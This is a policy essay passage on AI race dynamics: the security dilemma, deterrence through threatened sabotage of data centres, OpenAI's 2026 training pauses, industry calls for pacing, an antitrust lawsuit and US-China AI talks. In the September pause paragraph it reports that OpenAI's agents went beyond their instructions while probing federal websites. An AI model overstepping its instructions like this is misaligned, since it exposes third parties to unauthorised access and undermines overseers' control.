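When one country arms itself for defence, its rival may see a threat and arm in response, which leaves both less secure. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the Cold War nuclear build-up as an example. Neither superpower wanted the resulting danger, but each feared falling behind. Data centres make the dilemma harder to escape because the same chips can run medical research, cyber defence or weapons design, and satellite images don't show which. Arbel and Tokson argue that officials who call AI development a race can create the rivalry they fear, because each side then sees the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent.

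The worst outcome they describe is a pre-emptive attack. A country that believed its rival was about to build a weapon that could neutralise its defences might strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner suggests that advanced AI might find nuclear submarines, a prospect that could provoke such an attack. In the 2013 model, a large lead makes everyone safer, but the follower can only hurry or lose. If the follower can also attack, a large lead combined with high enmity may be the most dangerous position.

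*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using this danger as a deterrent. A country has little reason to rush towards dominance if its rivals will wreck the attempt. The paper calls this idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", which echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres.

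Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf show that a threat to attack data centres is credible against ordinary sites. But deterrence also requires each side to know what would provoke an attack and to detect that provocation reliably. A training run is harder to detect than a missile launch because it looks much like any other use of a data centre, and a false alarm could start a war. Countries could also weaken the deterrent by scattering their data centres or putting them underground, as Emirati officials have considered. If the threat works, it undermines the claim that the country that builds the most will lead, because its rivals could stop it from using what it had built.

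### Slowing down in 2026

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026 without waiting for its competitors. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, describes a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI slowed down because of a security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and its new monitoring system needs about 20 per cent as much compute as the work it monitors. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

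The second pause came in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI halted training on its latest models hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. By 23 October, OpenAI had resumed training with internet access barred, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

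These pauses contradict the view that competition makes any slowdown impossible. They also show how little a company has so far risked slowing down, since together they lasted about six weeks at most, which would use up only half of a three-month lead over China. Both followed incidents that had already embarrassed OpenAI and could have harmed it further, so they fit the 2013 model less well than models in which a careless developer bears its own losses. The early warning about Astra is more encouraging, because OpenAI acted on it before any accident with that model.

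Company leaders also asked for a slowdown that would cover their competitors. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called in September for "pacing the frontier", that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's request for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. American companies have almost no lead over one another, so one that slowed down alone could lose its place. Rules that bind them all could solve this problem. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front.

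An agreement among the companies themselves is legally risky. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from jointly holding back their products, because customers usually lose when they do. But it also makes it harder for teams to merge, share technology and agree on common aims, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model need no agreement, but they need to see each other's progress,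 and exchanging that information could also raise suspicions of collusion.

The American and Chinese governments face no antitrust law, but they have agreed on less than the companies asked for. At a summit in Beijing in May, they decided to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), in which former American officials argue that Washington would also learn about China's advances and weaknesses from the talks. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow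 Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Bessent later said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These steps resemble the modest ones Xiao Qian proposed, and they could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, and neither government has announced a way to verify one.

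After the September meeting, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because "we're leading China by a lot" and would keep it that way. Proponents hope a government will draw the opposite conclusion from a lead. A lead may make caution easier, but a government that treats the lead as the goal will not give up any of it to be more cautious.

Condon adds that Trump considers fears about AI overblown, which may explain the refusal better than competition does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies race when the risk is low, even though they could pace. A government that believes the risk is low has the same incentive, whether or not it is right, and a larger lead would change little for it. The planned exchanges on testing could slow the race more than the alert channel could, if they gave both governments evidence that the danger was greater than they had thought.
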